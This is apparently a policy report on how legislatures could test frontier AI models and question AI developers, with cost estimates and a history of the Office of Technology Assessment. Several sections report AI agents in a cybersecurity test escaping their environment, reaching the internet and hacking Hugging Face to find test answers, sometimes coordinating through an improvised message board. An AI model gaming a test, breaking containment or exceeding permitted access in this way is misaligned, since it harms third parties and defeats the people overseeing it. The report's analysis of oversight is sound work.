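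A few days later, on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced findings that outsiders couldn't check. They said that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. There may be good reasons to withhold the mathematics, since it could help attackers. But the proof checker can't be used without a proof, so a committee that wanted to test the companies' reassurance would need staff with security clearances and an agency willing to brief them.

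### What the legislative offices may do themselves

In section 6(c) of the 1972 Act, the U.S. Congress barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities "itself." OTA could still hire contractors to run tests, and section 6(e) let it ask an agency to lend it staff. A revived OTA could therefore pay a university to test a model or ask NIST to lend it an AI tester, though NIST could refuse.

The ban may not cover AI testing. Congress passed it when testing a technology usually required a building full of equipment. An AI tester mostly needs computers, which the Act let OTA buy or lease, and a lawyer could argue that three engineers with rented machines are not a test facility. Congress would have to vote OTA new money anyway, and it could settle the question by repealing the ban at the same time.

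GAO has more freedom and has used it. It bought prenatal supplements for laboratory tests, and it has tested the security of government computer systems by trying to break into them. In 1999 it reported that its staff had penetrated several important systems at a NASA center, including one that calculated the positions of spacecraft orbiting the Earth. This made the risk hard for NASA to dismiss as theoretical, and the finding was much harder to dispute than one from a paper review of the center's security policies would have been.

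That experience would help more with testing an AI company's security than with testing its models' behavior. A security tester either gets into the system or doesn't, and getting in once is enough to prove a weakness, whereas testers of a model's behavior often have to argue about what counts as a failure. GAO would also need the company's agreement or a new legal power before it tried anything similar on a private system.

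GAO is adding some of the necessary skills. According to its August 2026 AI strategy, GAO restored the post of chief technology officer in June, is recruiting people with AI expertise, and uses its Innovation Lab as a separate, secure space to try new uses of AI. It also plans to train staff to audit federal agencies' AI, including the safety and security implications. The strategy does not include a plan to test frontier developers' models. GAO would most naturally start with a model that an agency has already bought, because it has a right to the agency's records and could ask the agency for permission to run tests.

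### What the specialist testers have

The UK's AI Security Institute is much better equipped than any legislative office. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Developers also let it test leading models before release.

The Star reports that the institute has no regulatory power, so it depends on AI companies' cooperation, and that it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. A member of Parliament who wanted to know what it had found in a particular model might learn no more than a member of the public.

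The American institute, which sits within NIST, is smaller than the UK's. Most people know it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though NIST now uses a longer name in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Congress gave it $10 million last year, according to an April letter from House members posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026). The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. The higher figure fits better with Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The UK institute's £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate in The Star's article, or 5.9 times $15 million.

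CAISI also depends on developers' consent. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Commerce Department later removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reports, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. On 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports of that order. A senator who learns from the press that CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments is badly placed to check a developer's claims against them.

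METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, has no government backing, so it has to negotiate terms with each company. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it let METR test the model, read the model's written reasoning and ask questions about the training, but it required METR to submit its report for review before publication. So developers can share training information with a small group of outsiders when they choose to. A legislature's staff should not accept the same condition, because a report to a committee is much less useful if the company under scrutiny could object to it privately first. Letting the company check a draft for errors or trade secrets is more reasonable, provided it can't veto the findings.

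### Pay and recruitment

Transformer notes that companies such as Google and OpenAI offer salaries and stock that Congress couldn't match. The British government exempted its institute from the usual civil service pay limits. Even so, staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000). Most offers fall between £65,000 and that maximum, plus a generous pension. The Star reports that many of these staff gave up packages worth millions of dollars to work there.

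The American rules allow similar salaries. Most federal civil servants can't earn more than a little under $200,000, but NIST has a special authority to hire critical technical experts. A bill before Congress would extend that authority to 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary. Recruitment is still hard. At a January 2026 hearing, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Representative Jay Obernolte that the people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, said at the hearing that he thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, FedScoop reports.

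The British experience suggests that a public body can hire good people for much less than a company would pay them. But those recruits also got early access to leading models, a lot of computing power and a hundred technical colleagues. A legislative office that offered the same salary but only a public chatbot to test would find it harder to recruit. Model access therefore also affects recruitment, and an office without it will probably lose its best testers to one that has it.

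### What a small testing team would cost

The estimate below is for a hypothetical legislative team of 12, with eight testers and engineers and four people handling security, legal agreements, project management and writing for committees. It sets technical salaries at the highest level the UK institute pays below its senior leaders, and uses the reported cost of the HAWK work as a guide to the cost of model use in one serious investigation. The other figures are assumptions.

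| Item | Arithmetic | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and engineers | 8 × $195,000 | $1.56 million |
| Other staff | 4 × $150,000 | $0.60 million |
| Pensions, benefits and office costs | 30% of $2.16 million | $0.65 million |
| Model use and rented computers | 10 investigations × $100,000 | $1.00 million |
| Secure workspace and equipment | Assumed | $0.50 million |
| Outside specialists, such as biologists | Assumed | $0.50 million |
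| Total | | $4.81 million |

The UK institute's budget gives a rough check on this. Divided among 100 technical staff, the budget is about $890,000 a year per person, which also covers policy staff, computing and all other costs. At that rate, eight technical staff would cost $7.1 million a year. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so the true figure per person is somewhat lower, and a range of $5 million to $7 million seems reasonable.

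Model use is the cost most likely to grow. If an average investigation cost $500,000 instead of $100,000, the total would rise to $8.8 million, and the UK institute's warning about cheap tests suggests this could easily happen. Doubling the technical staff's pay would add only about $2 million. Developers might reduce the cost of model use by giving the team free access, but the team would then depend on a favor from the companies it was checking.

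Even $8.8 million is only about 1 percent of GAO's 2026 appropriation, so Congress could afford such a team. But the team could not check everything. If a full safety evaluation took four testers three months, eight testers could finish at most eight a year, and five or six is more realistic because they would also need time for training, holidays and urgent questions from members. Together, the big developers release new versions more often than that, so the team would have to choose the claims on which a vote or hearing depended.

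### Whether an office has to run tests at all

A legislature might not need its own testers. Medical regulators judge most new drugs from trials that the manufacturers ran, but they insist on the full data and employ people who know how trials go wrong. Similarly, CIRG could explain why the lattice attack was impractical without having discovered it. An office that only reviewed other people's tests could cover many more models, because reviewing a test takes far less time than running one.

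This argument is good, and it suits the people a legislature can realistically hire. It also has some support from experience with AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for some purpose. When outside reviewers examined a Google DeepMind safety case, they raised substantial new concerns that affected how far decision makers could rely on it.

The comparison with medicine fails on access to evidence. A drug company that withholds its trial data doesn't get its drug approved, so the regulator can wait for the data. A legislative office doesn't approve products, so it lacks that leverage. If the developer publishes only a summary, the UK institute keeps its findings private and CAISI can't publish, the office has very little to judge. It could still run its own tests of the public product, which would be limited but which nobody could block.

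Judging tests also takes some practice running them. Someone who has never built a test scenario may not ask whether the grading program missed anything, or whether the model failed a task because a tool was broken. Reviewers learn to ask these questions much faster by running a few tests themselves than by reading reports, which may not teach them at all.

A sensible minimum would be about four technical people who mostly reviewed other people's tests and repeated a small part of the important ones. At $195,000 each, they would cost $780,000, or about $1 million with benefits and office costs. Two modest investigations a year at $100,000 each would bring the total to about $1.2 million, a quarter of the cost of the larger team. They could rerun a public benchmark, grade a sample of transcripts or try a few new scenarios on a released model. To check a claim about training or an unreleased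 model, they would need the developer's records or access to the model.

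## Questioning developers about their objectives

A developer's plans, and the danger it will accept in pursuing them, depend partly on values and partly on money. Legislators who agree about every test result may still disagree about whether a company should build software that does its own research. Technical staff can't settle that disagreement, but they can help legislators find out what the company has chosen to do.

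In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, former OpenAI forecaster Kokotajlo (2026) told senators on 30 September that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. He said they planned to get there by automating AI research. He cited estimates that each company uses around half its computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that to about 10 percent.

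His figures are estimates, but they suggest a good question to ask companies, which know how they divide their own computing power. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all said in September that AI development needed to slow down. A committee could ask each of them what share of computing power goes to developing new models, then ask again six months later. If the share hadn't changed, they would at least have to explain what they had meant by slowing down.

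### Setting a statement against an earlier one

The cheapest tool for questioning developers is a good record of what their executives have already said. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Licensing a developer isn't quite the same as approving each model, so he may have been consistent. But a senator who had both statements at hand could have asked him what had changed.

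Senator Elizabeth Warren used this method in December 2026 on Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang had told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed, a company at the center of a scandal over chips diverted to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Warren pressed him on whether he really had, and afterwards accused him of lying to Congress. Whether or not he lied, Huang had to defend a specific claim or withdraw it. Warren needed a record of the interview to put him in that position, but no knowledge of AI.

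A committee can rarely get internal documents like the Facebook emails, so its staff usually have to work from what the company has published.

### A worked chain of questions

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went looking for the answers instead of solving it. They broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and might have held the answers. On 10 August, 29 members of the House of Representatives sent Altman 23 questions about the incident in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). Three of the questions are a good basis for a chain. They concern OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is its published policy on dangerous capabilities, or its plans for AI that improves itself.

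Staff would start by finding a conditional commitment, since nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to take safety seriously. For example, under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classifies its models by capability and must apply certain safeguards at certain levels.

They would then look for a case in which the company relied on the condition. In February 2026, according to the letter, OpenAI released a model without specific safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), even though it rated the model as high risk for cybersecurity. Its reason was that the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. That same month, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for this ability, though it had promised nearly a year earlier to develop ways of measuring it.

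The July hack gave members a reason to doubt the excuse, at least for newer models. OpenAI could fairly reply that the February model was not the one that escaped. Staff should expect that answer and prepare a follow-up question.

| Question | Likely way out | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| At what level had OpenAI classified the models in the incident, on what date, and who decided? | A general description of how it classifies models | Ask for the dated record, or confirmation that there isn't one |
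| Which safeguards did that level require, and were they working when the test began? | A list of safeguards added since | Ask only about the day the test began |
| If OpenAI thought these models lacked long-range autonomy, which test showed it? | The test was still under development | Ask why the company treated an unmeasured ability as absent |
| What result would make OpenAI stop work on AI that improves itself, and who could order the stop? | A promise to act responsibly | Ask for the person's job title and the last time anyone used the power |
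| What share of OpenAI's computing power goes to that work? | The figure is a trade secret | Accept a range, in confidence if necessary, and ask again in six months |

Casar and his colleagues asked the first two questions almost in this form. The third adapts one of theirs, and the last two are narrower versions of their question about whether OpenAI would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had the necessary guardrails. They put that question in the same item as a request to guarantee that no such incident would happen again. No engineer could honestly give that guarantee, and a company that wants to avoid the harder question about its aims can answer only the rest of the item.

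The questions move from facts to aims because, once a company has said which safeguards it lacked in July, "we will act responsibly" is a much weaker answer to a question about what it will build next year.

The members also checked Altman's public statements against each other. He had said in a podcast that OpenAI "paused training" after the incident, so they asked whether he meant all models or only the prototype involved, and on what basis any training had resumed. OpenAI had said it never intended to release that prototype, and the members asked whether the prototype belonged to the same family as the model the company was reportedly about to show the White House.

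### What OpenAI and Anthropic answered

OpenAI replied on 31 August that its engineers were building a way to shut AI systems down automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). It did not supply the logs the members had asked for. For much of the rest, it referred them to a blog post, a conference talk and outside investigations, including one by the non-profit METR.

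Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and listed nine matters that OpenAI had left open, including the classification of the models and whether the company would continue to pursue self-improving AI before guardrails existed. He wrote that OpenAI had not addressed the second matter. Anthropic had received a similar letter about its own security lapses. The company did not say how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their permitted limits in the past year, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

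The follow-up letter shows what careful technical reading can add. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 took part in the attack. But OpenAI let the investigators examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the agents had first broken through its internet boundary on 26 May. A member who read only the headline finding would not have known that the period examined began a month after that first breach. Kokotajlo compared METR's position to visiting Jurassic Park to investigate one death without being allowed to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

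The questions were already detailed, so better drafting alone would probably not have produced the missing answers. Casar's party was in the minority, so he couldn't issue a subpoena. The company could choose what to leave out, and the only immediate consequence was a second critical letter.

### Other questions from Congress

Republicans and Democrats in Congress both questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack. On 3 August, the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (MLex, *US Senator Blumenthal questions OpenAI about Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

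The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing continued after the company detected the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). OpenAI's spokesman told reporters that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). The company doesn't appear to have published answers to Hawley's questions.

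Kokotajlo testified at Hawley's hearing on 30 September, one day before those answers were due, so senators had to prepare without them unless OpenAI replied early. If the hearing had been two weeks later, staff could have compared the written answers with the outside investigations and told members which gaps to ask about.

A hearing's subject also limits what members can learn about developers' objectives. Hendrix (2026) reports in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* that the subcommittee heard in June 2026 from the head of Google's threat intelligence group and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Both were sensible witnesses on cyberattacks, but neither was the obvious person to ask how much risk Google would accept to finish its next model before its competitors.

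### The British letter

Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, also wrote about the Hugging Face hack, but to the government. In her letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, how the incident affected Britain's AI safety framework and whether the rules for reporting such incidents were adequate. She also asked what ministers had discussed with developers about containing their models, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

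The letter also raised a possible conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before letting him keep both jobs. This is also a question about objectives, since it concerns whose interests a public official would serve.

She asked for a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. As of early December, neither she nor the minister seems to have published one.

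Writing to the minister made sense because he answers to Parliament and OpenAI does not, but it limited what she could learn. She asked what confidence the government had in developers' testing, which a minister can answer with an opinion. He would have had to give a number and company names if she had asked, "How many containment failures have developers reported to you this year, and which companies reported them?"

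Parliament also has trouble reaching the government's own experts. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the AI Security Institute on 7 September that his Commons committee had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier. The institute had offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. A committee with its own technical adviser could at least have started preparing in July.

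### What insiders can add

Former employees can give legislators a firsthand account of a company's aims. The New York City Council heard from three on 5 October 2026, in its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo testified under subpoena, while Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, came voluntarily.

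For a committee's staff, Coxon's account of daily work was more useful than his headline-making prediction that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI. He said he had spent his last months at Anthropic trying to "automate" himself, and that AI now wrote most of the code at companies like Anthropic while people no longer checked it very carefully. A committee can ask Anthropic what proportion of the code it put into use last month was first read by a person.

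Turner testified about who the technology was for. He had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures for a deal with the Pentagon. He said Google signed the deal while the executives who received the proposals were still evaluating them, and that they never finished. A committee could ask Google when the executives received the proposals and when the company signed.

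Insiders may have grievances, and what they know goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so his evidence about its current plans deserves less weight than Coxon's about Anthropic's. Staff should use their testimony to decide what to ask each company to confirm or deny.

The companies' witnesses that day were less informative. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to send the head of the team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, while OpenAI, Google and Meta chose policy staff. Gioino reports that the four companies couldn't say how big the risk was. They stressed their focus on safety and the ways AI already improves people's lives. In *A Few of the Diseases Invoked by AI Execs*, Edwards (2026) accused them of invoking diseases to evade the questions.

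The council might have done better to ask more narrowly whether a company has made an internal estimate of the risk, and what estimate would lead it to stop. A company can answer those questions. Nobody knows the actual size of the risk, so "we can't say" is an honest reply when asked about it, as well as a convenient one.

Legislators who rely on insiders also need those insiders to feel safe. After OpenAI fired safety researchers in October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep its models paused until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

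### The November reports

On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies had fears about their most powerful models. Four senators responded within about a day. According to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), Mark Kelly called for independent examiners inside the companies, Bernie Sanders called for a pause in advanced AI development, and Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to act.

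None of the four statements, as Mills quotes them, includes a question to either company, and no congressional letter or hearing about the report seems to have followed by early December. Members could have asked each company how many finished models it had decided not to release, which tests had led to that decision, and what it was using those models for. The last question matters most, because a model that is too dangerous to sell may still be writing the code for its successor.

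### Whether expertise improves the questions

There is little research on questioning developers about their objectives. Ban, Park and You (2023), in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, studied about 74,000 congressional hearings held between 1960 and 2018. They found that some types of witness provide more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affect whom committees invite. Better staff could therefore help by suggesting better witnesses, but a chair who wants testimony that supports a particular view can ignore their suggestions. The study didn't test whether well-advised members get better answers.

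Two hearings illustrate the difference preparation can make, though two examples can't prove much. In April 2018, 44 senators questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg for about five hours, with five minutes each. Senator Orrin Hatch used some of his time to ask how the company made money when its users didn't pay. Zuckerberg replied that it ran ads, which an aide could have told Hatch beforehand.

By contrast, in the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti begins her questions to Narayan on 25 February 2026 by asking how Britain manages risks while developers are still designing AI. The minister lists existing laws. She quotes his department's written evidence back to him, then asks whether an AI system has to meet any mandatory conditions before anyone can deploy it. He says he has no single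 answer. Asked which regulators can block a system, he names only the rules on automated decisions. When she suggests that Britain has no real system of prior approval, he describes a policy of mostly checking compliance after release.

That admission became more important in July, because the Hugging Face hack happened during a company's internal tests, when there was no release to check.

Chakrabarti is a human rights lawyer, not an engineer. She had read the evidence, and the chair let her ask six questions in a row, so each could build on the last answer. A senator with five minutes can rarely do that, however well briefed. Giving one well-prepared member half an hour might improve a hearing more than giving every member an expert. Narayan was also an easier witness than a chief executive would be, because as a minister he had a duty to answer Parliament.

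Skeptics doubt that expertise would change much, because many members hold hearings to be seen. A member who wants a television clip has little use for details such as the date on which OpenAI classified a model. *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (Park, 2021) analyzed House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016 and found that members with less power over legislation grandstanded more. In later work, Park found that members who increased their grandstanding tended to win a larger share of the vote at the next election.

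Letters can serve publicity too. In October 2026 Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Private meetings offer less temptation to perform. Sanders arranged one in September for senators of both parties with experts including Geoffrey Hinton, though he picked experts who shared his worries (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

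The skeptics are probably right about televised hearings. They are less persuasive about the written work around hearings, where staff draft the letters and can spend a week on a company's reply. Members also already get help from outside the legislature. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, notes that six of the largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. In Britain, the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked the campaign group PauseAI for helping him prepare and urged colleagues to read its briefing, according to the text on Westminster Brief. PauseAI may have briefed him well, but it wants a particular outcome.

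A legislature's own staff could keep a dated record of each developer's commitments, the questions that members of any party have asked about them, and the answers, noting which questions went unanswered. This would be useful and would depend very little on members' motives. The record would include Casar's list of nine open questions, and a new chair with subpoena power could start there. Staff would have to note which company made each statement.

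## Whether the offices' work changes legislation

A study by a legislature's technical office may supply a clause in a law, lead a committee to drop a program, change a few members' votes, or give a chair a better question to ask at a hearing. A clause is the easiest of these to trace, because committees usually explain their bills in writing and often cite their evidence. Dropped programs leave fewer written records, and a changed vote is nearly impossible to prove because members rarely say how they would have voted without the study.

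Even a clear paper trail linking a study to a law can overstate the study's influence. Committees often request studies on matters they already intend to act on, so the study may have had no effect on the law that followed. A member may also cite a study to support a position he settled on years earlier. Scholars haven't agreed on how to measure this influence. In *Information as a Factor in Congressional Politics*, Bimber (1991) noted that scholars made competing claims about the role of expertise in Congress and defined it differently.

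Evidence that a study changed a law is stronger when the law closely follows the study's findings, or when someone with no reason to praise the office credits it. By both standards, the best example from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is probably its study of lie detectors.

### Lie detectors

In 1983 the Reagan administration was expanding the federal government's use of polygraphs, or lie detectors, to investigate leaks and screen people with access to secrets. It also authorized penalties for employees who refused a test. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), Jack Brooks, the Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, wrote on 3 February to request an assessment of the scientific evidence. The office based its study mainly on existing research and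 published it in November, nine months after the request.

An OTA study found "very little research or scientific evidence" that polygraphs were valid for screening large numbers of people. The House Committee on Government Operations, which had requested the study, used it in a report on polygraphs to the same Congress, giving it its own section.

The study's best-known effect came five years later, in a law about private employers. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) quoted OTA's finding when it recommended a bill to restrict the tests. The committee's data suggested that about 70 percent of tests screened job applicants, 15 percent were random checks on employees, and 15 percent were part of investigations into particular incidents. The committee found some evidence of validity only for the tests used in investigations. The bill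 therefore banned screening but let employers request a test after an incident such as a theft, with safeguards.

Screening is so unreliable partly because few of the people tested are lying. The committee said in its report that even a test that was right 95 percent of the time would label 47 innocent people guilty for every thousand people tested. That figure fits a group of 50 liars and 950 honest people. The test would wrongly fail 5 percent of the honest people, or about 47, and correctly fail about 47 of the liars, so half of those who failed would be innocent. In a theft investigation with a handful of plausible suspects, the guilty are a larger share of those tested, so a failed test is stronger evidence of guilt.

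President Reagan signed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act on 27 June 1988, according to *Legal Trends and the Lie Detector* (1988). The act left security firms and drug companies some right to use polygraph tests. Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, put the reduction in testing at 85 percent of the tests then given, which matches the sum of the committee's two screening categories.

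OTA can't take credit for the whole Act, because Congress would probably have restricted lie detectors without its help. Members had introduced almost 50 bills on the subject since 1973, a decade before the study came out. The Senate committee also heard from the American Medical Association that polygraphs did only somewhat better than chance, and from another witness who calculated that they wrongly labeled at least 400,000 honest workers a year. F. Lee Bailey, a well-known advocate of the polygraph, had told the committee that the short exams typical of workplaces didn't deserve the name.

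The study is more likely to have affected which tests the law banned. In November 1987 the House had voted 254 to 158 for a ban that exempted two industries. The Senate committee instead sorted tests by the strength of the evidence for them. This gave the committee a principle for compromise, and associations of bankers, railroads, restaurants and retailers that had opposed the House bill supported the Senate one. OTA's study was one of several sources for that principle, but it was the one Congress had commissioned for itself, and members of both parties had signed the request.

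Doubts about the polygraph did not lead every senator to support the bill. Dan Quayle, one of three Republicans who voted against it in committee, wrote that he did not believe the polygraph was valid, but he thought hiring and firing were matters for employers, unions and the states. Strom Thurmond objected on similar grounds. A technical office can show that a test doesn't work without settling which level of government should ban it.

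Quayle also noted that the bill exempted government employers and many military and intelligence contractors, even though the polygraph worked no better for them. The committee replied that the Constitution already protected public employees, that national security justified exempting the contractors, and that strict rules governed their tests. These were serious reasons, but government screening had prompted OTA's study, and Congress let that screening continue while applying the finding to private employers such as shops and restaurants.

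### What OTA's supporters said it saved

Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) often said that it had saved far more money than it cost. In a letter printed in OTA's last annual report, Senator Edward Kennedy wrote that it had done so "many times over," and Graves and Schuman repeat the claim in their case for a new office. Kennedy gave no figure. He had sponsored the law that created OTA, was vice chair of its Board, and wrote the letter just after losing the fight to save it.

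Clyde Behney, an OTA assistant director, gave an example of OTA's work changing legislation. In 1989 health organizations wanted Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, to pay for cholesterol screening. Behney said that OTA found this would cost $5 billion and could not show that it would make anyone healthier, and that Congress then rejected the legislation. He estimated that the savings could have funded OTA for 90 years. At OTA's budget of about $23 million a year, $5 billion would have funded it for more than 200 years, so his estimate doesn't fit well with the $5 billion figure.

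Curt Furberg, a professor of medicine, agreed in 1995 that the benefits were unproven and the spending unwarranted. His agreement supports OTA's analysis but doesn't show that the analysis caused the bill to fail. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had wanted Congress to close OTA and complained that its opinion was far from unique. His objection was reasonable, because if other experts were giving the same advice, Congress might have rejected the bill without OTA. Medicare started covering cholesterol blood tests in 2005, so any savings were temporary.

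Supporters also credit OTA's work on Social Security computers with large savings on computer purchases. The Social Security Administration's *Reports by OTA* confirms that OTA published major studies of the agency's computer technology in 1986 and 1994. But the existence of these studies doesn't show what the agency bought or what it would have bought without OTA's advice, and both are needed to check the claimed savings.

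The synthetic fuels claim is even harder to accept at face value. The Energy Security Act of 1980 created a federal corporation to subsidize substitutes for oil and gas, made from sources such as coal and shale. OTA's supporters say its doubts helped persuade Congress to abolish the corporation in 1985. But oil prices had fallen since 1981, which made the substitutes even less competitive, and the Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for energy subsidies. OTA may have given members good technical reasons for a decision the market was already pushing them toward, so it should not be credited with all the savings from abolishing the corporation.

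### Help with drafting

Peter Blair, who ran OTA's energy program, gave Statecraft an example of influence that didn't depend on savings. In the 1980s, many utilities were telling John Dingell, who chaired the House energy committee, that the electricity system would fail if Congress allowed more competition. OTA studied the question and found that competition was technically possible if Congress introduced it carefully. Blair recalls that Dingell was particularly grateful. Congress opened the wholesale electricity market to competition in 1992.

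His other example is the Clean Air Act, which Congress was debating in the late 1980s. After OTA published an assessment, both sides of the relevant committees asked its staff to model the effects of particular provisions, such as whether a clause would affect a given state. Senator Ted Stevens used to call this OTA's "shared staff" role.

Blair is an insider and has reason to remember his office's successes. Amo Houghton, the Republican who chaired OTA's Board in 1995, also listed the Clean Air Act among the laws OTA had worked on, but he was no more neutral. Still, the account of the Clean Air Act is believable because it describes ordinary work. A senator about to vote on pollution limits wants to know how they will affect power plants in his state, and few people without an interest in the outcome can tell him. OTA's staff had already done the study, so they had a model ready and could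 answer quickly.

Advice that analysts give directly to aides probably changes more clauses than a published report does, but it is much harder to trace. If an analyst tells an aide that a proposed limit would have no effect in Ohio and the aide rewrites it, the final law won't mention the analyst.

### Which committees asked, and why

Individual successes are weak evidence of how an office usually performs, because supporters remember the best ones. Lewallen (2023), in *Expertise for emerging technology*, avoided this problem by examining all the reports OTA published between 1974 and 1995. Almost every committee requested at least one report, but a few in each chamber requested a large share. These tended to be committees that members considered less prestigious. The reports also concentrated on a fairly small number of issues.

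Lewallen argues that reports have symbolic value, because receiving one signals that a committee's leaders are important enough to keep informed. He found that the reports helped raise those leaders' profile on science and technology but were not directly related to their immediate legislative efforts.

Lewallen's finding is evidence against the view that OTA's typical report led to a law. It also weakens the suspicion that committees mostly requested studies to support bills they were already writing, since requests should then have coincided with legislation. That suspicion remains reasonable for the lie detector law, which followed many earlier bills. But the finding does not rule out slower effects. The polygraph study, for instance, appeared more than four years before the Act, and its sponsors had not asked specifically about private employers.

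Other evidence suggests that experts are heard most early in lawmaking. According to Political Science Now's *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, which summarizes the Ban, Park and You study of congressional hearings, committees were more likely to hear from analytical experts when there was no bill yet. Once there was a bill, partisan incentives had more influence on whom they invited. A technical office that waits for a bill may therefore offer its analysis after members have moved from seeking information to seeking support.

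The same researchers found that committees which had relied on OTA before 1995 have not since managed to invite the same level of experts from research organizations. This is some of the better evidence that OTA made a difference, because it compares outcomes with and without the office. It isn't conclusive, because Republicans took over the House in 1995 after 40 years in the minority and had promised to cut committee staff by a third, so the committees lost more than OTA. The study also measured who testified, and committees can ignore even excellent witnesses.

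Bimber's later book about OTA, *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, used the office to test a theory about how an institution's structure shapes its experts' behavior. He argued that OTA stayed neutral because it served many committees, whose members disagreed with each other. This helps explain why opponents could both use its work, as they did on the Clean Air Act, but a report that both sides can quote is unlikely to decide the vote by itself.

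### What experiments have found

The best way to test whether advice changes what legislators do is to give it to some of them at random and compare them with the rest. In a study published in 2021, Crowley, Scott and colleagues matched researchers with randomly chosen US congressional offices to work on child and family policy, while other offices carried on as usual. The offices that received help came to place more value on research as a way of understanding issues, and the bills they introduced made more use of it.

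Offices that ask for help may already care more about evidence, which makes the OTA cases difficult to interpret. Here, offices were chosen at random to get help, so the result shows that regular contact with experts can change what legislators write.

This evidence does not show that contact changes the law, because Congress passes only a small fraction of the bills that members introduce. The subject, children and families, was also a favorable one, because researchers have published a great deal about it that no company can withhold. Advice about an AI developer would often concern facts that the developer keeps to itself, and researchers who don't know those facts can't pass them on, however well connected they are.

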